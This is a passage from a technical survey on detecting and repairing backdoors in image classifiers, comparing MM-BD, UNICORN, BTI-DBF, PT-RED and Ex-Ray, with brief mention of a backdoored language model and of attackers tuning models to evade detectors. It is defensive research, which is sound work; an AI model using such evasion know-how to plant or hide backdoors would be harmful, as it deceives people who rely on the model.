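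The explanation also doesn't fit all the detectors. Over the three network designs, FeatureRE found 46 of 60 BadNets models but only 33 of 60 Bpp models, and UNICORN found 49 BadNets models and 40 Bpp models. If these methods depended on prominent features, as the researchers argue, they should have done better on Bpp than on BadNets. Both did find fewer BadNets models than Neural Cleanse, which found 56, but only the original BTI-DBF shows the pattern that the explanation predicts.

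The penalty helped BTI-DBF on ResNet-18, where it raised detection from 5 to 18 BadNets models and from 0 to 20 blended ones. On the other two network designs, the version with the penalty also flagged 9 of 40 clean models. *REFINE* (2025) also shows a problem with blended triggers, giving an example in which BTI-DBF recovers a BadNets trigger well but, for a blended attack, returns a pattern very different from the real one. When *BAN* tested BTI-DBF for repair, the blended trigger still worked on every image afterwards, whereas the BTI-DBF paper had reported 8%.

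### The retest at low poisoning rates

In December 2025, Yang and colleagues included UNICORN and BTI-DBF in their tests with few altered images. UNICORN found 54% of all-to-one BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10 and flagged 48% of clean models. A flag from UNICORN would therefore be weak evidence that a model had such a backdoor, although the 54% excludes models flagged with the wrong target class.

They attribute the poor detection rates to the low poisoning rate, which was 0.1% for BadNets, compared with 5% in UNICORN's original test. Their results on GTSRB support this. UNICORN found 12% of BadNets attacks when the poisoning rate was 0.1%, but 98% when it was 3.2% and there were seven source classes. However, the poisoning rate can't explain the false alarms, since clean models are trained without altered images.

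BTI-DBF flagged every clean CIFAR-10 model. It takes the class the network predicts most often for the generated images as the target, so it always produces one. The researchers added a threshold on that class's share of the predictions so that a model could be classified as clean. Their first threshold was $1/K$, or 10% for ten classes, which the most common class will almost always exceed. They then raised it to 100%, and BTI-DBF still flagged 60% of clean models. For those models, the generator had apparently produced images that the network assigned to a single class, even without a backdoor.

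In the *BAN* experiment, the same method had raised no false alarms on 20 clean ResNet-18 models. Its results on backdoored models also look very different in the two studies:

| CIFAR-10 models | *BAN* experiment, flagged | Retest, 10% threshold | Retest, 100% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25% | 72% | 12% |
| Blend | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| WaNet | 35% | 34% | 20% |
| Input-aware | 95% | 32% | 32% |
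| Bpp | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Clean, wrongly flagged | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The retest columns count only detections with the right target class. Since BTI-DBF flagged nearly everything at the 10% threshold, its results there show how often it identified the right class. Even so, the order of difficulty reversed. In the retest, BTI-DBF did best on the simple triggers and worst on Bpp, which it had always detected in the earlier experiment.

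The poisoning rate can't explain the whole reversal, because it was 5% for the blended attack in both studies. The blended patterns may have differed. The retest used a 3 by 3 patch of noise, while the *BAN* paper specifies only random noise at 20% opacity. The decision rules probably differed as well, because BTI-DBF's developers had concentrated on repair, and anyone using it to judge a whole model needed to choose a rule for calling the model clean.

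### What "general" means for these detectors

FeatureRE and UNICORN can represent more embeddings than Neural Cleanse or PT-RED, which helped them detect warps and colour filters in their developers' tests. But a network that can alter images in more ways to imitate triggers can also find more changes that fool a clean model. The limits on mask size and visual similarity have to distinguish triggers from these other changes, and settings that did so for one team's models failed for another's. UNICORN's false-alarm rate was 5% in its developers' test and 48% in the retest.

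*BAN* adjusted UNICORN's settings on models already known to be clean or backdoored. An inspector couldn't have done this, nor could one have set the ABS threshold the way *MM-BD* did.

A detector described as general also has to catch simple triggers such as coloured squares, which a method that finds invisible warps can miss. In one study, the original BTI-DBF caught all the quantisation triggers but only a quarter of the patches. The number of altered images matters as much as the variety of triggers. BAN has the best published record of the four methods, but the retest didn't include it, and its developers' main detection test used patch attacks with a poisoning rate of 5%. At 1%, they measured an even lower loss outside the mask for BadNets, 0.17, and a patch backdoor can work at a tenth of that rate.

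## Testing the outputs without assuming an embedding

FeatureRE and UNICORN use flexible formulas but still have to find a trigger. Wang and colleagues developed MM-BD (maximum-margin backdoor detection), which avoids that search by measuring how far each class's logit can rise above all the others on any input. They expect this gap to be unusually large for the attacker's target class, whether the trigger is a patch, a perturbation or a warp.

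### The largest margin for each class

For each class $c$, MM-BD solves

$$r_c=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big].$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$, and $\mathcal X$ is the set of all possible images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the margin, the logit of class $c$ minus the largest logit among the other classes.

The search starts from random pixel values and changes them in small steps that widen the margin. If a value leaves the valid range, the search resets it to the nearest limit. A single run can get stuck at a local maximum, so the researchers start from 30 random images and keep the largest margin. The method needs no photographs, but the final image needn't resemble the attacker's trigger, so the inspector learns only which class is suspicious.

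One search per class takes little time. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD took 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse and about 343 for PT-RED.

MM-BD then uses the p-value introduced earlier, with a Gamma distribution $H_0$ fitted to all the margins except the largest, $r_{\max}$:

$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

Suppose nine of ten classes have margins that average 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and the tenth has a margin of 55. In a Gamma distribution with that mean and standard deviation, about 0.32% of values are above 55, so $p = 1-0.9968^9$, or about 0.03, and the detector reports a backdoor. If the largest margin were 52, about 1.3% of values would be above it and $p$ would be about 0.11, so the detector would not report a backdoor. With 43 classes and the same fitted curve, it would not report one even at 55, because the largest of 42 ordinary values exceeds 55 by chance about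 13% of the time.

### Why a backdoor should widen the margin

Natural features vary between images, as birds do in species, pose and lighting, but a trigger is much the same in every altered image. It also has to outweigh the features of the source class, which are still in the picture. Wang and colleagues argue that the network therefore overfits to the trigger, responding to it far more strongly than necessary. This raises the target class's logit and lowers the others, both of which widen the margin.

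They illustrate this with a small network that sorts points in a plane into three classes. They trained it on 500 points per class, plus either 10 or 100 backdoor points aimed at class 3. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with 10 backdoor points and 99% with 100. In both cases class 3 had an abnormally large maximum margin, and the effect was clearer with 100 points.

The drop in the other logits also matters. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single-pixel trigger and "deer" as the target, the researchers searched for the image with the highest "deer" logit, ignoring the other classes' logits. Those logits were still much lower than in a clean classifier.

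Maximising the logit alone is simpler but causes false alarms when some classes resemble each other. In a clean TinyImageNet classifier, an image optimised for "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", so its margin was small. If many classes have such neighbours, a class without one looks like an outlier. Maximising the margin directly makes the search avoid features that similar classes share, so most classes reach a fairly large margin.

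### The argument for a linear model

Wang and colleagues also give a short derivation. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, $g_c(x)=w_c\cdot x$, and the correct class leads by at least $\tau$ on every training image. The attacker adds a perturbation $v$ to an image $x_s$ from source class $s$ and labels the result $t$. The trained classifier gets this image "right", so

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot(x_s+v)\ge\tau.$$

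It also classifies the clean image correctly:

$$(w_s-w_t)\cdot x_s\ge\tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities removes $x_s$ and leaves

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v\ge 2\tau.$$

The trigger has to cancel the source class's lead and then build an equal lead for the target. If "automobile" leads "truck" by 5 on the clean image and "truck" leads by 5 with the trigger added, the trigger has shifted the difference between them by 10.

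This makes the idea plausible but does not guarantee that the detector works, even for a linear model. The maximum margin is at least $2\tau$ for the target class and at least $\tau$ for the others, but an ordinary class's maximum margin could also reach or exceed $2\tau$, particularly because the search covers all possible images and not just the training set.

The inequality also compares the target only with the source class, whereas MM-BD subtracts the highest of all the other logits. In an all-to-one attack, the inequality holds for every other class, so the trigger by itself has a margin of at least $2\tau$. In a one-to-one attack on automobiles, the trigger might raise the "bird" logit as much as the "truck" logit, so the argument is weaker when there are few source classes.

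It also assumes an additive trigger. For a patch or a warp, the same steps give a bound for the difference between the triggered and clean images. That difference varies from image to image and can contain negative values, so it may not be an image the search could reach.

The derivation fails in a deep network at the step that removes $x_s$. The trigger's effect on the logits depends on the picture underneath, so we can't split the logits of $x_s+v$ into one part for the picture and another for the trigger. The evidence that MM-BD works on real classifiers is therefore experimental.

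### Detection rates across embeddings

In the final version of *MM-BD*, the method detected these shares of backdoored CIFAR-10 models:

| Trigger | Nine source classes | One source class |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard (additive) | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| 1-pixel (additive) | 100% | 83.3% |
| BadNet (patch of noise) | 100% | 90.0% |
| Unicolor (patch of one colour) | 100% | 76.7% |
| Blend (patch at 20% opacity) | 100% | 86.7% |

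MM-BD's lowest detection rate was 76.7%. On the same attacks, Neural Cleanse fell to 33.3% and PT-RED to 13.3%, so MM-BD depended much less on the embedding. It wrongly flagged 13.3% of the clean models, fewer than either of the other detectors but still a lot for an inspector. If 100 of 1,000 models had backdoors, MM-BD would flag about 91 of them and about 120 clean models.

MM-BD also found triggers that none of the three basic formulas describes. With 10% of the training images altered, it detected all ten WaNet models and eight of ten models with input-aware triggers. For a clean-label attack, it detected all ten models when the attack success rate was 94%, but only one in ten when the rate was 11%, where misses are less serious because the backdoor rarely works.

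MM-BD did far worse in another group's test. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* ran it on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models from four datasets. MM-BD detected 35.1% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 19.4% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 31.9% and 26.0%, even though the researchers had retuned the threshold for each dataset and network design. They were promoting a rival detector, but they report details that are hard to dismiss. The next table covers eight patch triggers that differ in size, position, colour and texture.

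| Network design | CIFAR-10: backdoors found | CIFAR-10: clean models flagged | GTSRB: backdoors found | GTSRB: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 87.5% | 15% | 42.5% | 20% |
| VGG-16 | 18.8% | 40% | 85.0% | 15% |
| GoogleNet | 6.3% | 50% | 17.5% | 10% |
| ResNet-18 | 25.0% | 10% | 77.5% | 5% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 46.9% | 20% | 95.0% | 35% |

Wang and colleagues also used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, where they found at least 90% of the noise patches. In a further test on ResNet-18, MM-BD found five of 16 patch backdoors at a poisoning rate of 1%, four at 5%, and only one at 10%, so a shortage of altered images can't explain the gap. Under the overfitting argument, detection should rise with the poisoning rate. On the larger ResNet-50, MM-BD flagged 19 of 20 clean models.

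The statistic works on one group's ResNet-18 models but mostly fails on another's, so it evidently depends on something besides the backdoor. The two groups trained their networks with different optimisers, which may matter because the size of a logit depends on how training scales the weights, but neither group tested this.

HTell, the same paper's own detector, feeds random numbers directly into the last layers, without using an image, and checks whether one class gets an unusually large share of the probability. It found 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored models and flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones, in about 13 milliseconds per model. The researchers trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored example models to set its thresholds, whereas MM-BD, as Wang and colleagues designed it, needs no example models.

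### When the margin misleads

An all-to-all attack leaves MM-BD with no ordinary margins to compare against, but the margins still differ from those of clean models. Wang and colleagues built ten models with such attacks, and a fixed margin threshold separated them almost perfectly from ten clean models. But choosing that threshold requires clean models or other knowledge of the task, which Wang and colleagues assume the inspector lacks.

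Uneven training data can widen a margin without any attack. The researchers trained clean classifiers on 1,000 images of each CIFAR-10 class except trucks, for which they used progressively more images. MM-BD tolerated a moderate surplus of trucks but raised false alarms when the surplus became severe. Poisoning also enlarges the target class, but MM-BD can detect a backdoor without that imbalance. When the researchers planted one in a training set with exactly 4,000 images per class, the p-value was still $2.7\times10^{-7}$.

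Some classes are also naturally distinctive. If all the images of a class share the same features, those features act like a trigger that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues call this an intrinsic backdoor and say that ruling such cases out is still an open problem. They also showed that a large margin doesn't require a trigger. They trained a clean CIFAR-10 classifier with an added reward for a large margin in the truck class, and MM-BD reported a backdoor with a p-value of $1.2\times10^{-11}$.

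An attacker who controls training can do the reverse and suppress the target class's margin until MM-BD no longer detects the backdoor.

Natural features can also hide a real trigger, as an example from a text classifier shows. *CSO-LLM* describes a language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, with the phrase "Tell me seriously" as its trigger for "positive". The researchers ranked about 30,000 words and word fragments by how far each one shifted negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. The top-ranked words were praise, which would shift a clean model too.

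### Penalising what is normal for the class

In December 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which keeps the search from using features that are normal for the class being tested. Ordinary classes should then lose most of their margin, while the target class should keep the part that comes from the trigger.

Their argument again uses a linear model, and the statistic is the largest logit that an input of length 1 can reach. They assume that an ordinary class's weights are a sum of its own training images with non-negative coefficients:

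$$w_k=\sum_i\gamma_i\,x_i^{(k)}.$$

The target's weights have an extra term for the triggered images:

$$w_t=\sum_i\gamma_i\,x_i^{(t)}+\alpha b,$$

where $b$ is an image that carries the trigger. Without further conditions, the largest logit for each class is the length of its weight vector. Now require the input to be perpendicular to every clean training image of the class. For an ordinary class the logit becomes exactly zero, because its weights consist only of those images. For the target, the largest logit is the length of the part of $\alpha b$ that is perpendicular to the class's clean images.

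Suppose a two-dimensional feature space has natural features along the first coordinate and the trigger along the second. An ordinary but distinctive class has weights (5, 0), and the target class has (3, 2). Their largest logits are 5 and $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6, so the wrong class stands out. If the search can use only the second coordinate, these maximums become 0 and 2.

The assumptions are strong. In the usual multiclass version of the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, each correction also subtracts the misclassified image from the weights of the class the model wrongly chose. An ordinary class's weights then include other classes' images, and its logit doesn't fall to zero. The assumptions can also fail when the training set is large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and each class has 5,000 training images, which usually span the whole space and leave no perpendicular direction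 for the trigger.

In practice, CSO replaces the strict condition with a penalty and applies it to the network's internal features. It uses ten clean images per class. For each class $t$, it first learns a mask $m_t$ over the features of the last convolutional layer. It uses the objective from BTI-DBF, which is that the masked features should be enough to recognise the class and the remaining features should not. BTI-DBF itself learns a single mask for all classes.

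If $A(z)$ stands for the features of a candidate image $z$, and $D_t$ for the clean images of class $t$, the penalty is

$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{A(z)\cdot\big(m_t\odot A(x)\big)}{\lVert A(z)\rVert\,\lVert m_t\odot A(x)\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The modified MM-BD then searches for

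$$\max_{z\in\mathcal X}\Big[g_t(z)-\max_{k\neq t}g_k(z)-\lambda C_t(z)\Big]$$

and uses the margin it reaches as the detection statistic. The maximum with 0 stops the optimiser from earning a reward for features that point away from the class. Without it, detection of one-to-one BadNet attacks fell from 96% to 70%. The exact weight mattered less, with values of $\lambda$ from 200 to 800 giving detection rates of 90% to 96%.

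The penalty removes one of MM-BD's advantages, because the inspector now needs clean images. Five images per class worked nearly as well as ten, but with one per class the false-alarm rate rose to 30%.

### Results with few altered images

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on their CIFAR-10 models with low poisoning rates. The table also includes "mixed-label" attacks, a more selective form of the one-to-one attacks. Mixed-label triggers move fewer images from classes the attacker didn't choose than one-to-one triggers do, 25% instead of 54% for BadNet and 4% instead of 36% for the single pixel. Each cell shows the result for MM-BD before the slash and for MM-BD with the penalty after it.

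| Trigger | All-to-one | One-to-one | One-to-one, mixed-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 82% / 92% | 66% / 96% | 40% / 70% |
| Chessboard | 100% / 100% | 32% / 78% | 0% / 66% |
| 1-pixel | 100% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 20% / 94% |
| Blend | 98% / 100% | 52% / 84% | 12% / 78% |
| WaNet (warping) | 90% / 88% | 0% / 20% | – |
| Input-aware | 76% / 84% | 10% / 48% | – |
| Bpp (quantisation) | 0% / 36% | 0% / 36% | – |

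The penalty helped most where MM-BD was weakest, and it cut the false-alarm rate from 14% to 4%. The 4% comes from two false alarms in 50 runs on only ten clean models, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

At low poisoning rates, these results don't support Wang and colleagues' description of MM-BD as effective for any number of source classes. The clearest evidence is from WaNet, where MM-BD found 90% of the all-to-one attacks and none of the one-to-one attacks, even though the poisoning rate was 5% in both settings and the one-to-one attack was slightly more successful. This fits the gap in the linear derivation, which, for a single source class, guarantees the target a lead over that class only.

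At a poisoning rate of 10%, MM-BD found 66% of the all-to-one Bpp attacks instead of none, and the modified version found 88%.

The penalty may also remove part of the signal for some triggers. At the last convolutional layer, images with a Bpp or input-aware trigger had an average similarity of about 0.6 to the target class's natural features, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the other triggers. But high similarity alone doesn't prevent detection. The modified MM-BD still detected 90% of the attacks that used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", where the similarity reached 0.64.

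Yang and colleagues also added the penalty to other detectors. With it, Neural Cleanse's detection rate rose from 26% to 54% for all-to-one WaNet attacks and from 44% to 74% for input-aware ones, while its false-alarm rate hardly changed (from 28% to 30%). PT-RED's false-alarm rate fell from 38% to 28%.

The penalty did not reliably fix embedding mismatch. With it, PT-RED's detection rate rose from 0% to 54% on all-to-one BadNet patches, but only from 10% to 12% on one-to-one patches. On GTSRB, the rate fell from 44% to 42% for all-to-one patches and rose from 22% to 36% for patches with seven source classes. A version that maximised the logit instead of the margin, also with the penalty, found 46% of the mixed-label single-pixel attacks, compared with 94% for the margin, which supports the original choice of the margin as the statistic.

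### No assumed embedding, but unequal sensitivity

MM-BD's formula contains no embedding function, so the method isn't restricted to particular kinds of embedding. This is an advantage over Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, but it doesn't make MM-BD equally sensitive to every trigger. MM-BD assumes that the trigger makes the target class's margin unusually large, rather than assuming how the trigger enters the image, and some triggers enlarge the margin much more than others.

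Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. They consider a detector that has to work for every possible distribution of clean data and every sufficiently different distribution of backdoored data. If $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible data points and $\alpha$ the permitted error probability, such a detector can exist only if the number of training examples $N$ satisfies

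$$N\,(N+L)\ \ge\ L\,\big(\beta\,|\mathcal X|-1\big),\qquad\text{where } L=-\log(2\alpha).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much the clean and backdoored data may overlap. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, $|\mathcal X|$ is at least $256^{3072}$, so for ordinary values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the required $N$ has about 3,700 digits. The bound holds even if the detector is given the training set and the exact clean distribution.

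Real photographs and attackers are far less varied than the theorem allows, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific settings. They rule out a detector that works without any assumption, stated or unstated, about the attack.

In practice, the triggers that MM-BD finds hardest include one of the simplest. In Wang and colleagues' own tests it found every BadNet model on CIFAR-100 but only six of ten chessboard models. They observed that a chessboard changes many neurons' activations slightly, while a patch changes a few neurons' activations a great deal. That may be why the chessboard produces a weaker outlier, though they didn't test the connection. The low-poisoning results on TinyImageNet, for all-to-one attacks, show the same weakness:

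| Detector | BadNet | Chessboard | Input-aware | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-RED | 40% | 88% | 14% | 0% |
| MM-BD | 96% | 28% | 0% | 22% |
| MM-BD with the penalty | 98% | 48% | 28% | 12% |

PT-RED, which assumes an added perturbation, detected far more of the chessboard backdoors in these models than either version of MM-BD, and it raised no false alarms. The modified MM-BD missed about half of the chessboard backdoors.

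## Inspecting a classifier when the embedding is unknown

Even detectors that don't assume a particular embedding miss some triggers, so an inspector needs several detectors, chosen to cover the attacks that matter for the model's intended use. Each extra detector also adds false alarms, and much of the work is limiting them and finding out what an alarm means.

### Deciding what to look for

The inspector starts by listing the triggers an attacker could realistically use. If the classifier will process images from a car's camera, the attacker has to get the trigger in front of the lens, which favours patches and ordinary objects. If it will receive image files from strangers, the attacker can edit every pixel, so the list should also include faint perturbations, blends, warps, colour filters and quantisation. The inspector should also consider who trained the model, because a dishonest trainer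 could have tuned it to defeat a particular detector.

The list should also cover source classes. A pairwise search of all 43 traffic sign classes in GTSRB may take too long. If the worst outcome is a misread stop sign, the inspector can run 42 searches, from stop signs to each other class, and use a pooled search for attacks that affect every class. The inspector should record which pairs this leaves out.

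Detectors used together should have different weaknesses. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm both search for a patch with a soft mask, so running one of them with PT-RED is more useful than running both. MM-BD with the penalty on natural features is a sensible third choice because it doesn't assume a particular embedding. If the inspector doesn't trust the trainer, BAN is worth adding because it did well against attacks that require control of training.

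### Calibrating the detectors

Published false-alarm rates may not apply to the model being inspected, as MM-BD's results on another group's ResNet-50 models showed. Where possible, the inspector should run every detector on clean models with the same architecture, a similar number of classes and similar training. Clean models for a similar task may be easy to get or train, even when there are none for the same task.

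The number of clean models limits what the calibration can show. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is $r$, the chance that it flags none of $n$ independent clean models is

$$(1-r)^n .$$

If a detector's false-alarm rate is 10%, the chance of seeing no alarms on 29 clean models is just under 5%, so an inspector who sees none can be fairly confident that the rate is below 10%. The same confidence that the rate is below 5% requires 59 clean models without an alarm, and below 1% requires 299.

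The inspector can also plant backdoors in some of these models, preferably at low poisoning rates, and count how many each detector finds. This takes a lot of computation, but it is the most direct way to learn how far to trust a negative result for this kind of model.

The inspector should also repeat each search from several random starts, as MM-BD does. For a patch search, the inspector should keep the smallest successful patch for each class across all starts, then run the outlier test once. Repeating the whole test and treating any alarm as a detection would produce more false alarms, up to 23% for five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. For a fair comparison, the clean models need the same number of starts as the suspect model.

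### The cost of combining detectors

Suppose two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, their false alarms are independent, and the inspector rejects a model if either one flags it. The combined false-alarm rate is

$$1-0.95^2 = 9.75\% .$$

To bring it back to 5%, the inspector has to run each detector at about 2.5%, which makes each of them miss more backdoors.

The actual false-alarm rate can be much higher, because many detectors exceed their nominal rate. In the final version of *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues combined PT-RED with ABS. The pair found at least 93% of the additive backdoors in each CIFAR-10 test and at least 87% of the blended ones. For opaque patches, the rate ranged from 57% to 97%. But the pair cleared only 66.7% of the 30 clean models. PT-RED alone raised seven false alarms (76.7% cleared) and ABS alone raised two (93.3% cleared). Together they should have flagged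 at most nine clean models, but 66.7% means they flagged ten, so the three figures can't all come from the same runs. Either way, an inspector using both would reject about a third of clean models.

MM-BD alone found 91% of the backdoors on average, compared with 86% for the pair, and raised far fewer false alarms.

Rejecting a model only when both detectors flag it would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25% if their false alarms are independent, but it would undo the benefit of choosing detectors with different assumptions. PT-RED misses most opaque patches, so this rule would miss them too, even when the other detector catches them.

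Widening a single search has a similar drawback. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) examined TrojAI's second round, where the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When they let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. The maximum trigger size in a search is therefore another setting to record.

#### TrojAI's ensembles

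An inspector with labelled example models can learn how much weight to give each detector. Reese and colleagues tried this with the confidence scores from the TrojAI teams' detectors. They fitted two kinds of combination on one set of models and tested them on a held-out set. The table gives the held-out cross-entropy for the four image-classification rounds. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores about 0.69.

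| Round | Best single detector | Linear combination | Support-vector combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |

Both combinations beat each individual detector in all four rounds on the models used to fit them, but on new models they clearly did so only in rounds 3 and 4. In round 2, the linear combination did worse on new models than answering 50% every time.

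Reese and colleagues suspect overfitting, made worse by detectors that make the same mistakes. The held-out scores fit this explanation. The average correlation between pairs of detectors was highest in round 2 (0.86), where combining them failed, and lowest in round 3 (0.71), where it helped most. But four rounds are not much evidence, and two accurate detectors will also correlate because both are right.

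In a second study, the TrojAI researchers combined 17 round 3 detectors from three teams in a random forest, which averages many small decision trees. Its cross-entropy on held-out models was 0.148. A forest using only five detectors, drawn from all three teams, did about as well at 0.149, while the best forest limited to one team's detectors did worse at 0.233. However, the researchers fitted these forests to 288 labelled models, and an inspector without such a collection has to use stricter thresholds.

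### When few models have backdoors

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but backdoors are presumably much rarer among the downloaded models an organisation would screen. The table assumes that 10 of 1,000 models have one, and applies the detection and false-alarm rates that Wang and colleagues list for MM-BD on CIFAR-10 at four p-value thresholds.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
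|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 11.3% | 9 | 112 | 8% |
| 0.02 | 88.0% | 11.3% | 9 | 112 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 85.3% | 6.7% | 9 | 66 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 82.3% | 0% | 8 | 0 | 100% |

At the usual threshold, about 12 of every 13 alarms are false. The strictest threshold produced no false alarms and missed one backdoor, but the sample was small. If that result rests on the 30 clean models in the paper's main experiment, a detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 9.5% would still produce no false alarms one time in twenty. At that rate, it would flag about 94 of the 990 clean models, and 8% of its alarms would be real, the same as at the usual threshold.

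The zero is also the best of four results on the same models, so it looks better than it is. An inspector who wants to use 0.005 should set it in advance and test it on new clean models. It's still a reasonable choice for screening many models, since it loses less than a tenth of the detections.

### Following up an alarm

An alarm is a reason to investigate the class it flags. The inspector can repeat the search with new random starts and different clean images to see whether the same class is flagged again. If the detector produces a trigger, the inspector can test it on images the search didn't use, one source class at a time. The inspector can also look at the trigger itself, because a patch that resembles the target class may have nothing to do with an attack.

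Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it seems. Reese and colleagues found that, in most rounds, 4% to 14% of clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These models tended to have had more adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed images) than other clean models.

#### Triggers that nobody planted

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels showing features of a junco (a small songbird), such as its eye and beak, made a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for such natural triggers in 56 models from the internet, most of them image classifiers. They found 315, with at least one in every model, whereas existing scanners for planted backdoors found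 at most 65. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a model classify 93.82% of 50,000 ImageNet images as a single class.

The TrojAI researchers found weaker natural triggers when they optimised patches on clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. In the clean models, no small patch on the sign worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers almost always worked on 100%. An 80% cut-off would separate these two groups, but it would wrongly flag Tao and colleagues' ImageNet model as backdoored. The inspector therefore has to learn from clean models of the same kind how well natural triggers usually work.

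#### The Ex-Ray check

Liu and colleagues developed Ex-Ray to determine whether a trigger found by another detector is natural or planted. A natural trigger should work through the same internal features that normally distinguish the source class from the target class.

Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of features in a late layer that makes the network swap its answers when the features are exchanged between source and target images. This gives a mask $M_1$ with values between 0 and 1. It then does the same with clean source images and the same images carrying the recovered trigger, which gives $M_2$. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

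$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i})\;>\;\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big).$$

If the masks sum to 10 and 8 and their overlap sums to 6, the overlap is 75% of the smaller mask, so the trigger is natural for any $\beta$ below 0.75. Because the optimisation is noisy, Ex-Ray also tests whether each mask works in place of the other. If every trigger found in a model is natural, Ex-Ray labels the model clean.

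The table shows ABS's results on TrojAI's training models before and after the Ex-Ray check. Liu and colleagues let ABS search for large triggers so that it would produce many false alarms for Ex-Ray to remove.

| Round and trigger | Backdoored models found by ABS | Left after Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged by ABS | Left after Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
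| 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

At the round 2 rates for polygons, ABS alone would raise 9 true and 391 false alarms among 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored. Adding Ex-Ray would reduce these to 7 true and 34 false alarms. But Ex-Ray also dismissed 15% to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found, so it is better suited to deciding which alarms to investigate first than to clearing a model. An attacker could also build a trigger from the target class's own features, such as the pieces of a dog's face that Yang and colleagues used for the class "dog", and Ex-Ray might then misclassify it as natural.

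A natural trigger is reassuring to a buyer who suspects the supplier, but it's nearly as bad as a planted one for a buyer who worries about what a stranger could do to the model in use. Liu and colleagues argue that people can use a model that has natural triggers, with discretion, but should not use one with planted triggers, because it is malicious. Tao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Ex-Ray, stress that an attacker with a copy of the model can exploit either kind.

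### Repair also depends on the embedding

If further checks confirm the alarm, the safest response is to replace the model. If no replacement is available, the inspector can try to repair the model, but a repair that works for one embedding may fail for another.

Wang and colleagues tested several repairs on their CIFAR-10 backdoors. Their own method, activation clipping, caps each neuron's output as low as possible without changing how the model responds to clean images. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then retrains the model. Neural attention distillation (NAD) retrains the model on clean images, guided by a copy that has already had some retraining. The table gives the attack success rate for all-to-one attacks, with the number of clean images per class in the headings.

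| Trigger | Before repair | Clipping (20) | Clipping (500) | Fine-pruning (500) | NAD (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 89.5% | 4.0% |
| Unicolor | 98.4% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 86.9% | 1.8% |
| Blend | 96.9% | 9.9% | 2.3% | 75.5% | 2.1% |
| 1-pixel | 91.3% | 9.0% | 2.4% | 71.6% | 2.2% |
| Chessboard | 99.9% | 99.5% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 3.0% |
| *Accuracy on clean images* | *91–92%* | *88–91%* | *90%* | *91–92%* | *81–88%* |

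With 20 images per class, clipping nearly eliminated the BadNet backdoor but had almost no effect on the chessboard, which raises many activations slightly, so few of them reach the clipping limit. Fine-pruning worked best on the chessboard and worst on the patches. NAD worked on everything but lowered accuracy by between 3 and 10 percentage points.

Neural Cleanse repairs a model by retraining it on correctly labelled images carrying the recovered patch. Although Wang and colleagues supplied the true target class, the single-colour backdoor still worked on 93.2% of images after this repair.

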